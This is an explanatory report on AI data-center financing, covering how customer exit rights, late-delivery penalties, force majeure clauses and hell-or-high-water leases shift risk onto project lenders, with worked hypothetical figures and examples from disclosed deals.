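# Cancellation rights, exit clauses and force majeure in AI data-center contracts, and the risk they pass to lenders

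## How an AI data center loan depends on one customer's contract

An AI data center is a building full of specialised processors, along with the substations, cables and cooling equipment they need to run. Many companies that use these buildings do not own them. A developer builds the site, borrows most of the cost, and repays the loan from a single customer's payments under a long contract. That contract can allow the customer to cancel, leave before the term ends, or delay payment, and the lender carries much of the risk that the customer will do so.

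Investors borrow to build AI data centers because the projects cost so much. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh put the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power connections and $5.6 billion for chips and other equipment. Large technology companies tend to buy much of the equipment with their own money and leave the building and power supply to outside investors, who often borrow 70 to 80 percent of the cost of those parts. At that rate, they would borrow roughly $2 billion for this campus. Project loans for data centers totaled about $170 billion worldwide in 2025, up 57 percent from the year before, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026).

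"It's much harder today to finance a data centre," one executive told the Financial Times in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, quotes this remark and reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, a steep drop even though single months are a noisy measure. Lenders were also reading contracts more closely. Two sources in Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) said that investors and lenders were examining operating deadlines, service obligations and the conditions under which large technology customers could reduce or end their commitments. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says that Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, which had all helped to lead big loans for Oracle's sites, had grown more cautious.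 It also links the closer reading of contracts to a notice in which Oracle invoked events beyond its control at a site in New Mexico.

Lenders had other worries besides exit clauses. Ma (2026) reported in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that the head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg in late October that the bank was nearing its lending limit for the sector. A bank in that position will turn away a project even if its lease is flawless.

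### From the AI lab to the lenders

The data center that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has the usual chain of payments. OpenAI buys computing capacity from Oracle, which leases the data center from a project company. This company is a separate legal entity that owns only this site, signs its contracts and borrows against them. According to Quinn Emanuel, JPMorgan and the investment firm Blue Owl put about $13 billion into the company, $10 billion of it as debt. OpenAI's payments help Oracle cover its rent. The project company uses the rent to pay its running costs and then its lenders, and its owners keep what is left.

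Customers like this arrangement partly because it keeps most of the debt off their own balance sheets. The customer often takes a minority stake in the project company, signs a long lease and perhaps adds a guarantee. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, call this "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), because the customer's obligations work much like debt without appearing as debt. The lenders are banks, insurers, bond investors and private credit funds, which lend their investors' money directly to borrowers.

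OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh doubts that either could support borrowing on this scale on its own. When they buy capacity from a large cloud company that leases the data center, the loan in effect relies on that company's credit instead. At Abilene, Oracle would ordinarily still owe rent if OpenAI paid late, because the lease and the sale of computing capacity are separate agreements, but it would have to find the money elsewhere.

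A neocloud, a smaller company that mainly rents out AI computing capacity, has fewer financial resources. Lenders therefore often ask for a backstop, a stronger company's promise to pay or to take over the contract. The developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion in bonds to build a site in Barker, New York, for the neocloud Fluidstack, which signed ten-year leases. Google, which neither owns nor rents the site, agreed to pay a termination fee or assume those leases if Fluidstack defaulted, so the bondholders depend on Google's promise.

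Separate project companies can also make a lender's portfolio look more varied than it is. A bank might hold loans to six of them in six states, all with the same tenant. *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model by Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su of how financial trouble spreads through such links. When the two economists removed the payment spillovers among key firms in a bad economic scenario, private losses fell by roughly 30 percent. The model doesn't estimate the probability of that scenario, but it suggests that when a customer leaves one site, lenders to its other sites should pay attention.

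### Why lenders study the contract more closely than the building

A lender with recourse to the parent company can pursue that parent for whatever the borrower fails to repay. Oracle itself is the borrower in its $18 billion bond sale of September 2025, so it owes the money regardless of what happens to any one data center. A non-recourse loan to a project company generally limits the lender to the project's assets and income, plus any guarantee. If rent stops, the developer can in principle hand over the site without repaying the rest of the debt.

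The lender would then hold a building with dense power systems, specialised cooling and a layout designed around racks of graphics processors. Converting an AI data center to ordinary cloud computing is slow and expensive, as Quinn Emanuel points out, and a lender is most likely to need a buyer when demand for AI computing has fallen and other sites are also for sale. The building is worth most with a paying tenant, so a valuation that assumes one largely reflects the value of the lease.

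The lender also relies on the customer's credit, because the project company has no long record of profits and no other business. The project company can pledge the customer's promise to pay for many years, say from Meta or Oracle, as security for the loan. But a credit rating measures how likely a company is to pay what it owes, and an exit right changes what it owes. If the lease lets a tenant leave, even one with excellent credit can stop paying without defaulting.

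The fund managers Blue Owl, Ares and Blackstone all defended their lending in late October by pointing to the length of these contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). But a ten-year contract offers little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days, as Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, points out in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. Hepp estimates that about $250 billion of financing depends on specific facilities and, typically, the payments their tenants have promised.

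Customers want exit rights partly because chips and cooling systems change quickly, and a site that suits today's equipment may suit the next generation badly. A cloud company that also owns data centers may want to move work out of leased buildings and into its own if demand falls. Lenders would prefer a fixed income until their loans are repaid. Exit clauses are a compromise between these interests, and a customer that many developers want as a tenant can presumably get better terms.

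### Leases and compute contracts

A data center loan can depend on either a lease or a compute contract. Under a lease, the tenant rents space with power and cooling and usually installs its own servers. The tenant generally pays for the building to be available, so it owes the full rent even if it leaves half its racks empty. Under a compute contract, the customer buys computing capacity from a company that supplies and runs the chips.

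The seller of computing capacity must therefore obtain the chips, connect them, and keep the system working to an agreed standard. If it falls short, the customer may have grounds to pay less or leave, even if the building is finished and in good order. A lender relying on a compute contract has to judge the seller's competence as well as the customer's credit. A landlord's lender can worry less about how well the tenant's servers perform, though poor performance may still hurt the tenant's business.

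The collateral also differs. Chicago Booth's Hepp says that faster processors replace existing ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. When CoreWeave, a neocloud, arranged a $7.5 billion loan in 2024, it pledged both its chips and its customer contracts. Because the chips become outdated so quickly, the contracts arguably gave lenders more protection than the chips did.

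One data center can involve both a lease and a compute contract. A neocloud may lease a building from a developer, fill it with chips, and sell the capacity to an AI lab. The building's lenders rely on the lease for repayment, while the lenders who financed the chips rely on the compute contract. If the AI lab cancels, the neocloud loses its income at once but still owes rent. The developer and its lenders may not lose money until the neocloud runs out of cash. A building lender who has read only the lease could therefore miss the most important clause, which is the AI lab's right to cancel the compute contract.

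Deals do not always fit the labels. In June 2026 Apollo and Blackstone created a company to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lease includes no building, and the lease payments service the debt. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the difference if the payments stop and the chips sell for less than the company owes. Whatever the agreement is called, a lender still has to establish what would entitle Anthropic to stop paying.

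### Before and after the rent begins

Lenders fund a data center's construction before it earns any rent, sometimes for years. The project company behind Hyperion, Meta's data center in Louisiana, raised $27 billion of debt in October 2025, but Meta's leases don't begin until 2029. Until then, the lenders depend on the developer to finish the site and on Meta to accept it. If a customer can cancel because a project is late, the lenders may be left with a half-built data center and no tenant.

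Developers commonly finance construction and the first years of operation with a mini-perm, a loan of two to five years, and then replace it with longer-term debt. Quinn Emanuel reports that banks often grant the original loan on "booked-but-not-billing" revenue, meaning the customer has signed but doesn't owe any payment yet. The new lenders, however, want to see that the tenant is paying. An exit right in this period therefore threatens both the rent and the refinancing that the first lenders are counting on.

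Once rent begins, lenders watch the debt service coverage ratio, which is the project's income after running costs divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. If the ratio falls below 1, the project company cannot meet its debt payments from income and must draw on reserves, ask its owners for money, or default. Suppose a company has borrowed $2 billion at 7 percent interest, earns $260 million a year after running costs, and owes its lenders $200 million a year in interest and principal. Its ratio is 1.3. These figures are invented to show how a clause can affect the payments, but they are about the right size for the building and power supply of a 200-megawatt campus.

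If the customer cancels and nobody takes its place, the borrower's income falls to zero, and so does the ratio of income to debt payments. A new tenant may not bring in enough to cover those payments. If it brought in 30 percent less, the borrower would have $182 million a year and a ratio of 0.91, leaving it short of cash even with the site full.

A clause can also shorten the period over which the customer pays, and the annual coverage ratio is a poor guide to this risk. At $200 million a year, the company needs about 18 years to repay the loan. If the customer exercises a right to leave after five years, the company will have reported a healthy ratio of 1.3 in each of those years and will still owe about $1.65 billion. The ratio only compares one year's rent with that year's debt payment. To see whether the rent will last as long as the debt, a lender has to check the contract for the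 earliest date the customer can leave.

Rent can also start late. Suppose it starts six months late while the debt payments keep to their original schedule. The company earns $130 million in its first year against the $200 million it owes, a ratio of 0.65, and someone has to cover the $70 million shortfall. The customer may still pay the full rent if the lease runs six months longer to make up for the late start, but the lenders' due dates do not move unless the loan agreement provides for it or the lenders consent. With a mini-perm, a delay also shortens the record of rent payments that the company can show to the next lender. A four-year loan on a site that takes two years to build leaves two years of rent to show, and a one-year delay cuts that record in half.

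## Exit rights when a data center is delivered late

If a data center is delivered late enough, many contracts let the customer leave without having paid anything. By then the developer has already spent most of the loan, so lenders can lose more than a few months of rent. This exit right usually comes at the end of a longer clause that sets out what each side owes from the first day of delay.

### From the promised date to the right to leave

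A late-delivery exit clause starts with a delivery date and a definition of delivery. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the developer's May 2025 lease with CoreWeave for a 100-megawatt building in Ellendale, North Dakota. The lease sets a separate target date for each of the building's four data halls. It also provides for an outside firm to test the building's infrastructure and certify that it works, so a building that looks finished can still be late. Rent normally starts only after delivery too. Fluidstack's ten years of rent to TeraWulf, for instance, begin only when the site is complete, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025).

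A developer usually draws a construction loan in stages as the work goes on, so by the promised delivery date the lenders have paid out nearly all of it. The earlier hypothetical loan was $2 billion at 7 percent, for a 200-megawatt campus whose building and power supply cost $2.6 billion. Interest on that loan comes to about $380,000 a day, and there is no rent to pay it.

Many developers then get a grace period during which they owe the customer nothing. Interest still accrues, and 30 days of it would add about $11.5 million.

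After the grace period, the developer owes the customer a fixed sum, called liquidated damages, for each day of delay. The two sides agree on the amount in advance so that nobody has to prove the loss later. US courts generally enforce the sum if it was a reasonable forecast of the loss when the parties signed, but they may refuse to enforce one that only punishes the developer.

Some contracts use credits instead of cash penalties, and the customer deducts them from later bills. A cash penalty falls due while the project company has no income, so the money has to come from a construction reserve, the owners or a guarantor. Applied Digital, for example, has guaranteed what its subsidiaries owe CoreWeave. Credits reduce the rent the project company collects in the first years of the lease. If the invented campus ran up $150 million in credits and the customer deducted half in each of the first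 two years, income after running costs would drop from $260 million to $185 million a year. Debt payments are $200 million a year, so the coverage ratio would be about 0.93 even though the tenant had moved in and was paying rent.

The customer may leave if the site is still not ready by the long-stop date, which American contracts, including the Ellendale lease, often call the "Outside Completion Date". Before then, the customer can collect penalties but has to wait. Suppose the long-stop date falls 180 days after the promised date, with a 30-day grace period and a penalty of $1 million a day. By then the developer would owe the customer $150 million and would have run up about $69 million in interest. Together these would use up more than a third of the owners' $600 million in the project, which absorbs losses first. The lenders would have their full $2 billion in the site when the customer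 became free to leave.

The customer exits by giving notice. Under the Ellendale leases, CoreWeave would then owe nothing further, including any termination fee. The contract's wording determines whether the developer still owes the penalties that have built up. It also determines the deadline itself, since many contracts extend deadlines for force majeure or delays the tenant causes.

### Three months, 180 days and $5 million a day

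*AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) gives two examples of these deadlines. The October article, on the Chinese financial site JRJ, draws on interviews with more than 30 bankers, asset managers and others involved in data center financing. A hedge fund turned down a deal after finding that a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A partner at a top-ten law firm, who works on financing for data center developers, had seen similar deals in which the customer for computing capacity could leave after a delay of 180 days or more.

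Two anecdotes from unnamed people suggest how little room for delay some developers have, though they can't establish how common such terms are. Quinn Emanuel cites the consultancy Bain & Company on waits of eight to 24 months for equipment, and says that a grid connection can take up to five years. A developer waiting months or years for a transformer could easily misjudge its arrival by three months without having managed the project badly. An extra three months would help with a late transformer but probably not with a grid connection that slips by a year.

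The date on which an exit right arises depends on both the number of days allowed and when the count starts. If a contract allows exit "after 180 days", those days might run from the promised delivery date, the end of a grace period or a date that the parties have already moved once. A lender comparing two contracts has to work out the calendar date on which each right arises.

AI data center tenants have also begun demanding more than $5 million for each day of late delivery, up from about $1 million earlier in the year, according to an October 2026 report by The Information cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Penalty Clauses Surged to $5M a Day* (2026). These are opening demands, and developers may have bargained them down. EconoTimes' *Data Center Tenants Seek Daily Penalties for Late Power, Facility Delivery* (2026) calls them requests and says that nobody has yet established who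 would ultimately bear the cost.

A 180-day delay would cost the developer $900 million at $5 million a day, or $180 million at the earlier rate. Both sums assume that the penalty runs from the first day and has no upper limit, but some contracts set one. The Ellendale lease, for example, caps the landlord's total liability at a figure that the companies redacted from the public copy.

A $900 million penalty would be one and a half times the owners' stake in the hypothetical 200-megawatt campus. The daily rate is also about seven times what that campus would earn per day after running costs, so tenants are presumably asking for it at much larger sites. A one-gigawatt site with the same proportions would earn about $3.6 million a day, and its owners would have about $3 billion invested. The penalty would take 30 percent of that stake, and the daily rate would still exceed the site's daily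 earnings.

The tenant's own losses may be even larger. Chips and other equipment for a 200-megawatt campus cost about $5.6 billion, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. If the tenant has already bought this equipment and expects it to last five years, the equipment loses roughly $3 million in value each day it sits in storage. For a one-gigawatt campus, the loss would be about $15 million a day, three times the penalty. A tenant that hasn't yet taken delivery of its chips has a much weaker case for asking for that much compensation.

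### Late-delivery terms in three deals

Most data center contracts are private, but companies listed in the United States must disclose the main terms of important ones. Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025) describes a five-year contract under which the neocloud supplies Microsoft with computing capacity from a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey, for about $17.4 billion. Applied Digital's Ellendale leases cover two buildings totaling 250 megawatts and should bring it about $7 billion over roughly 15 years. Fluidstack's first two leases with TeraWulf cover just over 200 megawatts.

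| Contract | What gives the customer the right to leave | Time or means to put it right | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nebius, compute contract | Nebius misses the delivery date for one block of capacity | A grace period of undisclosed length, and the chance to offer other capacity | End that block; the contract also provides for damages for late delivery |
| CoreWeave and Applied Digital, leases | Applied Digital fails to meet installation and delivery requirements by a specified date | The time between the target date and the final date, which is not public | End the affected lease without paying a fee |
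| Fluidstack and TeraWulf, leases | Construction runs more than 180 days past the target date | 180 days | End the leases, in which case Google's backstop never starts |

The three deals put different amounts of income at risk from a single missed date. Nebius is delivering its capacity in nine blocks, or tranches, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). It delivered the first in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. If the blocks were equal in size, each would be worth a little over $1.9 billion. One late block would leave the other eight in place, but this helps a lender less when one cause, such as a missing power line, delays all of them. At Ellendale, CoreWeave can end the whole lease for a building.

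Microsoft's contract with IREN, another neocloud, also comes in stages. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reports that IREN handed over the first of four phases in August 2026, about nine months after signing, with the other three due later that year. Microsoft was by then using part of what it had ordered, so before cancelling the rest it would have had to weigh the inconvenience of splitting its work between suppliers.

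Nebius can also keep its contract by offering capacity from another site. This suits a compute contract because the customer may not care much which building its computing comes from. A landlord with a single unfinished building has nothing to substitute. However, the protection depends on how much spare capacity Nebius has, and neoclouds may have little in a year when customers are willing to pay for everything they can get.

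Microsoft has agreed to pay nearly $7 billion upfront, about 40 percent of the contract price. The Energy Mag notes that the payments depend on Nebius deploying the capacity and making it available. They can help pay for later blocks once the early ones are running, but lenders cannot count on them during construction of the first blocks. The two sides' obligations also begin only when Nebius confirms that it has raised any extra financing it needs. Nebius planned to raise some of that money by pledging the Microsoft contract as security, so lenders had to assess a contract that would not fully bind Microsoft until they or someone else had agreed to lend.

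TeraWulf's bondholders are the most exposed to this risk, because Google's promise to back Fluidstack begins only when the lease does and so doesn't cover construction. If the work runs more than 180 days late and Fluidstack leaves, Google, the strongest company in the deal, owes the bondholders nothing. They have lent $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent, so 180 days of interest comes to about $122 million. Quinn Emanuel reports that the rating agency Fitch considered the construction schedule "a bit aggressive or accelerated".

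Google pledged its right to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each to the construction lenders, as protection until its backstop begins. The pledge could be worth a good deal while TeraWulf is doing well. But if Fluidstack left, TeraWulf's share price would probably fall, reducing the pledge's value just when the lenders needed the money.

A tenant's better credit doesn't remove its exit right. In March 2026 CoreWeave transferred the lease for the larger Ellendale building to a subsidiary and moved half of the smaller building to the same subsidiary under a new lease on much the same terms. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) reports that the related CoreWeave debt was rated A3, well above CoreWeave's own BB, and argues that the change was good for Applied Digital's noteholders. It may well have been, since the tenant became more likely to pay what it owed. But the transfer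 covered all of CoreWeave's rights under the larger building's lease, including the right to leave without a fee if the building was delivered too late.

### A delay as an option

Once the long-stop date passes, the customer can keep the contract or drop it, even for reasons unrelated to the delay. It may want less computing than it expected, have found it cheaper elsewhere, or have finished a building of its own. The developer can dispute whether the site was late, but it will usually find the customer's motive harder to dispute, because the right to exit depends on the date.

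Suppose the tenant of the invented campus agreed to pay $300 million a year for ten years, leaving the project company $260 million a year after running costs. By the long-stop date, rents for similar sites have fallen 20 percent. If the tenant leaves and signs elsewhere, it saves $60 million a year, or $600 million over the term. If the developer finds a replacement at the new rent, the project company will earn $200 million a year, exactly what it owes its lenders each year. If rents had risen 20 percent instead, the tenant would have stayed and paid the agreed rent.

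Lenders rely on a long lease to keep income steady when the market weakens, but a customer with a free exit is most likely to use it then, when the next customer will pay less or can't be found. Computing prices can also move by much more than 20 percent. Quinn Emanuel said in March 2026 that rental rates for Nvidia's H100 chip had fallen by roughly 70 to 90 percent since 2023. A customer that had fixed its price early in that period would have had a strong reason to look for a way out.

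The customer can also use its option to leave to negotiate a lower rent in return for staying. A 10 percent cut on the invented campus would reduce the project company's income to $230 million and its coverage ratio from 1.3 to 1.15. The lenders would lose half of their margin of safety, even though no cancellation would be recorded. The developer would probably accept the cut, and so might its lenders, because the alternative is an empty building.

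CoreWeave can end the Ellendale leases at any time by giving notice and paying a specified fee. If Applied Digital misses the final delivery date, CoreWeave can end them without paying the fee. If CoreWeave already wanted to leave, the delay is therefore worth at least the amount of the fee to it.

However, the tenant can use this option only if the developer is late enough, so a lender that trusts the construction schedule can give it little weight. Many tenants would also lose money by leaving. On the earlier figures, a tenant that had to wait a year for another site would save $600 million in rent but lose about $1.1 billion in the value of its idle chips. Leaving makes sense for a tenant that has somewhere else to put its equipment or no longer needs the capacity.

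Penalties therefore hurt lenders when capacity is scarce and the tenant stays to collect them, while exit rights hurt lenders when capacity is plentiful and the tenant leaves. 24/7 Wall St. took the $5 million demands as a sign that tenants wanted capacity faster than developers could supply it, which would make departures unlikely in the autumn of 2026. But a lender deciding then whether to finance a new site had to guess market conditions on that site's long-stop date, perhaps two or three years later.

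### Microsoft's withdrawals in early 2025

The best-known test of the option argument came in February 2025, when analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled leases totaling a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two private data center operators in the United States. According to the analysts, Microsoft had in some cases cited delays in delivering buildings or power, a tactic Meta had also used when it cut spending in 2022. They suspected that Microsoft had more capacity coming than it needed.

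In March TD Cowen added that over six months Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of capacity it was in the process of leasing in the United States and Europe. This time the analysts attributed the retreat mainly to Microsoft's decision not to support some additional training work for OpenAI. The Financial Times reported the same month that Microsoft had dropped some agreements with CoreWeave over missed deadlines, but CoreWeave denied that any customer had cancelled. Microsoft said only that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas and still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year.

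If TD Cowen was right, Microsoft used this option when the sites were late, but left for a reason of its own. The evidence is limited, because the analysts relied on conversations with people in the industry and the leases never became public. Much of the two gigawatts had not reached a signed lease, so Microsoft needed no exit right to abandon it. Some of the delays may well have been bad enough to drive away a customer that did want the space.

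Microsoft was giving up sites in February 2025, but it signed the Nebius contract that September and the $9.7 billion IREN contract in November. This makes it less clear that Microsoft had simply run out of demand. Either its needs had changed or it wanted different sites that would be ready sooner. TD Cowen said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft left behind. That probably spared some developers and their lenders a loss, but it depended on two other very large customers wanting space at the time.

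A late data center does not automatically lose its customer, particularly when computing capacity is hard to buy elsewhere. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because an outside developer was behind schedule on a data center. The affected customer agreed to a new delivery schedule and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value, chief executive Michael Intrator told analysts on a call covered by Fortune (2025). The customer may not yet have had the right to leave, or may have had it and preferred to wait.

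Lenders may also learn of a delay late. Shareholders suing over CoreWeave's data center in Denton, Texas, allege that the company's building partner, Core Scientific, began to warn of delays nine months before CoreWeave lowered its forecast. If that is true, a 180-day period could have begun and ended before a lender relying on CoreWeave's public statements knew that the site was delayed.

### Why customers insist on the right

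A customer has good reason to want a long-stop date, after which it can cancel if the data center still hasn't been delivered. It has made plans for the capacity and may have promised computing to its own customers, who will hold it responsible. Without a long-stop date, it would have to go without the capacity or rent a second site while still committed to the first. If the first site then opened, it would owe rent on both.

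Penalties alone don't protect a customer from late delivery, because a project company with no income may be unable to pay them, and a cap may stop them from accruing long before the site is ready. The right to leave lets the customer give up on a failed project and look elsewhere. It also gives the developer a strong reason to promise a realistic date, which lenders should want as well.

The harder disagreement is over how long the tenant should have to wait before it can cancel. On the hypothetical campus, each extra 90 days costs the project company about $35 million in interest, while a tenant with its chips already in storage loses about $275 million. The tenant may therefore see a three-month limit as generous to the project company. But if the tenant leaves, the lenders stand to lose the income that was going to repay $2 billion, so they would rather wait another three months if that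 gets the building open with the tenant still there.

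## Force majeure clauses and leases that require rent whatever happens

A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a party's duty when a listed event beyond that party's control prevents it from performing. A developer can often use one to push back the long-stop date. Tenants can also invoke these clauses, which may delay the rent that repays the loan. Some leases prevent this by making rent due whatever happens to the site.

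### How a force majeure claim works

A typical force majeure clause lists events such as wars, strikes, floods and government orders, then adds a general phrase about other causes beyond a party's control. The party asking for relief has to prove that such an event happened and that it caused the failure to perform. Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) gives the example of a contractor that is already 60 days behind on its electrical work when a new tariff takes effect, and so will struggle to blame the tariff for the whole delay. In a dispute over a Texas winter storm, a federal court in New York rejected a gas seller's claim that government orders had stopped its deliveries, because the seller had lowered that buyer's priority hours before the orders came.

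The clause's wording determines how closely the event must be linked to the failure to perform. If the event must "prevent" performance, a developer that could buy a transformer elsewhere at a higher price probably has to buy it. If the event need only "hinder" or "delay" performance, the developer has a better claim.

The claimant must also give notice, often within 10 to 30 days, and try to limit the damage. In a 2012 Delaware bankruptcy case, a company lost its extension because it had not followed the notice procedure, although the court agreed that a force majeure event had occurred. In *J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy v. Miami Wind* (2022), a New York court held that stalled turbines did not excuse wind farm operators' missed deliveries. The operators had promised electricity and could have bought it from someone else. A data center developer waiting for the grid might likewise have to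 consider temporary generators or opening the site in stages.

A successful force majeure claim usually suspends the duty to perform while the event lasts. In a New York decision on FindLaw about a January 1996 snowstorm, the court accepted that the clause might excuse late delivery but held that the defendants still had to deliver. Some clauses also let a party end the contract if the event lasts beyond a set period.

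Many force majeure clauses don't excuse a party from paying money. For a lender, this exclusion can matter more than the list of events the clause covers. In Delaware, a landlord sued the cinema chain Regal over rent from the pandemic, when the government had closed the mall. The leases, quoted in a court opinion on Justia, required rent in full and on time despite a force majeure event, and the landlord won. In another case, described by the law firm HMB, Regal obtained relief for the time it couldn't use its theater, under a lease that tied rent to its ability to occupy the space and use it as a cinema.

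### What New York courts require

New York law governs many large financing contracts, and its leading case on force majeure is *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987). Kel Kim Corporation leased an empty supermarket in 1980 to use as a roller skating rink and promised to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. When its insurer declined to renew in 1985, Kel Kim said it could find nobody willing to insure a rink for more than $500,000. The landlords told it to fix the problem within 30 days or leave. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled for the landlords, even though Kel Kim had obtained full coverage by then.

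Kel Kim argued that performance was impossible, a defense that general contract law allows even without a force majeure clause. The court said this defense works only when performance is objectively impossible because the contract's subject matter, or the means of performing it, has been destroyed. The cause must also be something the parties could not have foreseen or guarded against in the contract. Kel Kim had specifically promised to keep the insurance, so it could have foreseen trouble getting it.

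Its force majeure argument failed too. The clause covered labor disputes, failure of utility service, restrictive laws, war, bad weather and "other similar causes". The New York Court of Appeals held that a force majeure clause ordinarily excuses a party only if the clause specifically includes the event, and that the general words cover only events of the same kind as those listed. The listed events were ones that would interfere with running a business on the premises, whereas the insurance protected the landlords.

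Frustration of purpose is a separate defense that applies when a party can still perform but an unforeseen event has made performance pointless. In the textbook English case, a man hired rooms to watch a coronation procession in 1902. The procession was called off, so he could still have used the rooms but had no reason to. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose* notes that this defense may be broader than impossibility but is still narrow. A tenant that could still use a data center, but less profitably, would have a weak case.

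Higher costs and financial trouble seldom excuse a party under any of these rules. In *Miami Wind*, the court also refused to treat a jump in energy prices as force majeure. New York courts rejected an economic downturn as an excuse in one case. In another, *Macalloy v. Metallurg* (2001), they rejected costly environmental rules that had led a company to close its plant voluntarily. The clause in that case included the words "plant shutdown", but according to the extract on Leagle, the court still required circumstances beyond the company's control.

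Judges have applied similar reasoning to rent. LexisNexis' *The Courts Have Spoken* describes how Justice Bluth, who heard many pandemic lease disputes in New York, asked a tenant to imagine a landlord who finds that market rents have risen far above the agreed rent. If that landlord can't escape the lease, a tenant whose business has gone badly presumably can't either. So a fall in the price of computing may give a customer a strong motive to use a late-delivery exit, but it would do little to support a force majeure claim.

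Other courts can be more generous. A federal court in Texas excused a gas supplier after a winter storm because replacement gas would have cost far more than the contract price. Delaware courts have been willing to enforce broad general wording between sophisticated companies. A lender therefore needs to know which law governs each contract, since different laws may govern the lease, the construction agreement and the power contract.

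### Permits and power connections

If power arrives late, the party that promised to provide it is the one that needs an excuse. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* (2025) advises that a lease for an unfinished site may need to settle whether the landlord or the tenant deals with the utilities. If the tenant takes on that job and a regulator then refuses the permit, the tenant's position is rather like Kel Kim's, because it promised to obtain something that a third party then refused to give.

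Courts have rejected similar excuses. In a New York case published on Leagle, the plaintiffs couldn't get enough water pressure to install a sprinkler system. The court held that they could have foreseen the problem and covered it in the contract. In 2024 a federal court in New York rejected a carbon credit developer's defense that political turmoil in Brazil, bad weather and regulatory delays were to blame. Both decisions concerned defenses under general contract law. A force majeure clause can give more protection if it names permit or grid delays, but some courts still require the event to have been unforeseeable, so a careful drafter would state whether the clause requires this.

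The force majeure clause in Kel Kim covered "failure of utility service", and the court treated interruptions to utilities as the sort of problem the clause addressed. Late power is closer to such an interruption than the missing insurance in that case was. But a court reading the words narrowly might hold that a service has to start before it can fail. It might also decide that a regulator who refuses a permit under existing rules has not imposed a "restrictive" law or regulation.

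A harder case is a lease in which one clause lists permit delays as force majeure events and another makes the tenant responsible for power. Quinn Emanuel says that if a contract assigns the risk of a foreseeable event to one party, that event does not trigger force majeure. The tenant could reply that it had agreed to try to get power without guaranteeing the result. That argument would be reasonable if the tenant had promised only to apply for the permit and pursue the application diligently, but much weaker if it had promised to have power at the site by January 1.

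The date of the contract also matters. By 2026, developers and tenants knew about grid queues, transformer shortages and local opposition to data centers, so they could hardly call these problems unexpected in a new lease. Parties can also exclude a known problem from force majeure while still covering the wider category it belongs to. A commercial lease on CapEdge counts pandemics as force majeure but excludes delays from COVID-19 that were reasonably foreseeable and avoidable. A data center lease could exclude delays from a known grid queue in the same way.

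### Claims by the developer and by the tenant

A developer's force majeure claim usually helps lenders by keeping the tenant bound for longer. The hypothetical campus has a $2 billion loan, a long-stop date 180 days after the promised delivery date, and late penalties of $1 million a day. If a flood stops work for 90 days and the clause applies, the tenant cannot leave until 270 days after the promised date. If the clause also suspends penalties, the developer saves $90 million. The claim preserves the future rent, but interest on the loan keeps accruing and the claim brings in no cash to pay it.

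The loan agreement may not allow the same extension, so a developer could have a valid excuse under the lease and still miss the completion date it promised its lenders. The construction contract and the lease can also differ. If the builder gets 60 extra days because of a strike but the lease doesn't excuse delays from strikes, the developer may owe the tenant $60 million in penalties and be unable to recover them from the builder.

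Claiming force majeure is also risky for the developer, because if a court rejects the excuse, the tenant may be able to treat the notice as a refusal to perform. New York law lets a party to some complex long-term contracts demand assurance that the other side will perform, and treat a failure to give it as a breach. In a 2025 case that Quinn Emanuel cites, a buyer was entitled to end a contract after the seller sent a force majeure notice about a delay. That ruling relied on rules for the sale of goods, so it may not apply to a building lease. Still, a developer that exaggerates a delay to protect its deadline could give a reluctant tenant an earlier way to end the lease, so its lenders would benefit from reading the notice before the developer sends it.

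A tenant's force majeure claim hurts lenders because it postpones rent while interest on the loan continues. If the clause excludes payment obligations, the tenant can't use it to pay rent late. But the start of rent may depend on an event, such as the site getting power. If the tenant is responsible for the power, an excuse for late power also delays the rent, and the tenant hasn't missed a payment because none is due yet.

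### Hell-or-high-water clauses

A hell-or-high-water clause requires the tenant to pay rent whatever happens to the site. The tenant typically agrees not to withhold or reduce rent because of damage, lost power or a dispute with the landlord, and gives up defenses that might otherwise end the lease. It can still sue the landlord for breaking a promise, but must keep paying meanwhile. A lender can then concentrate on whether the tenant can pay.

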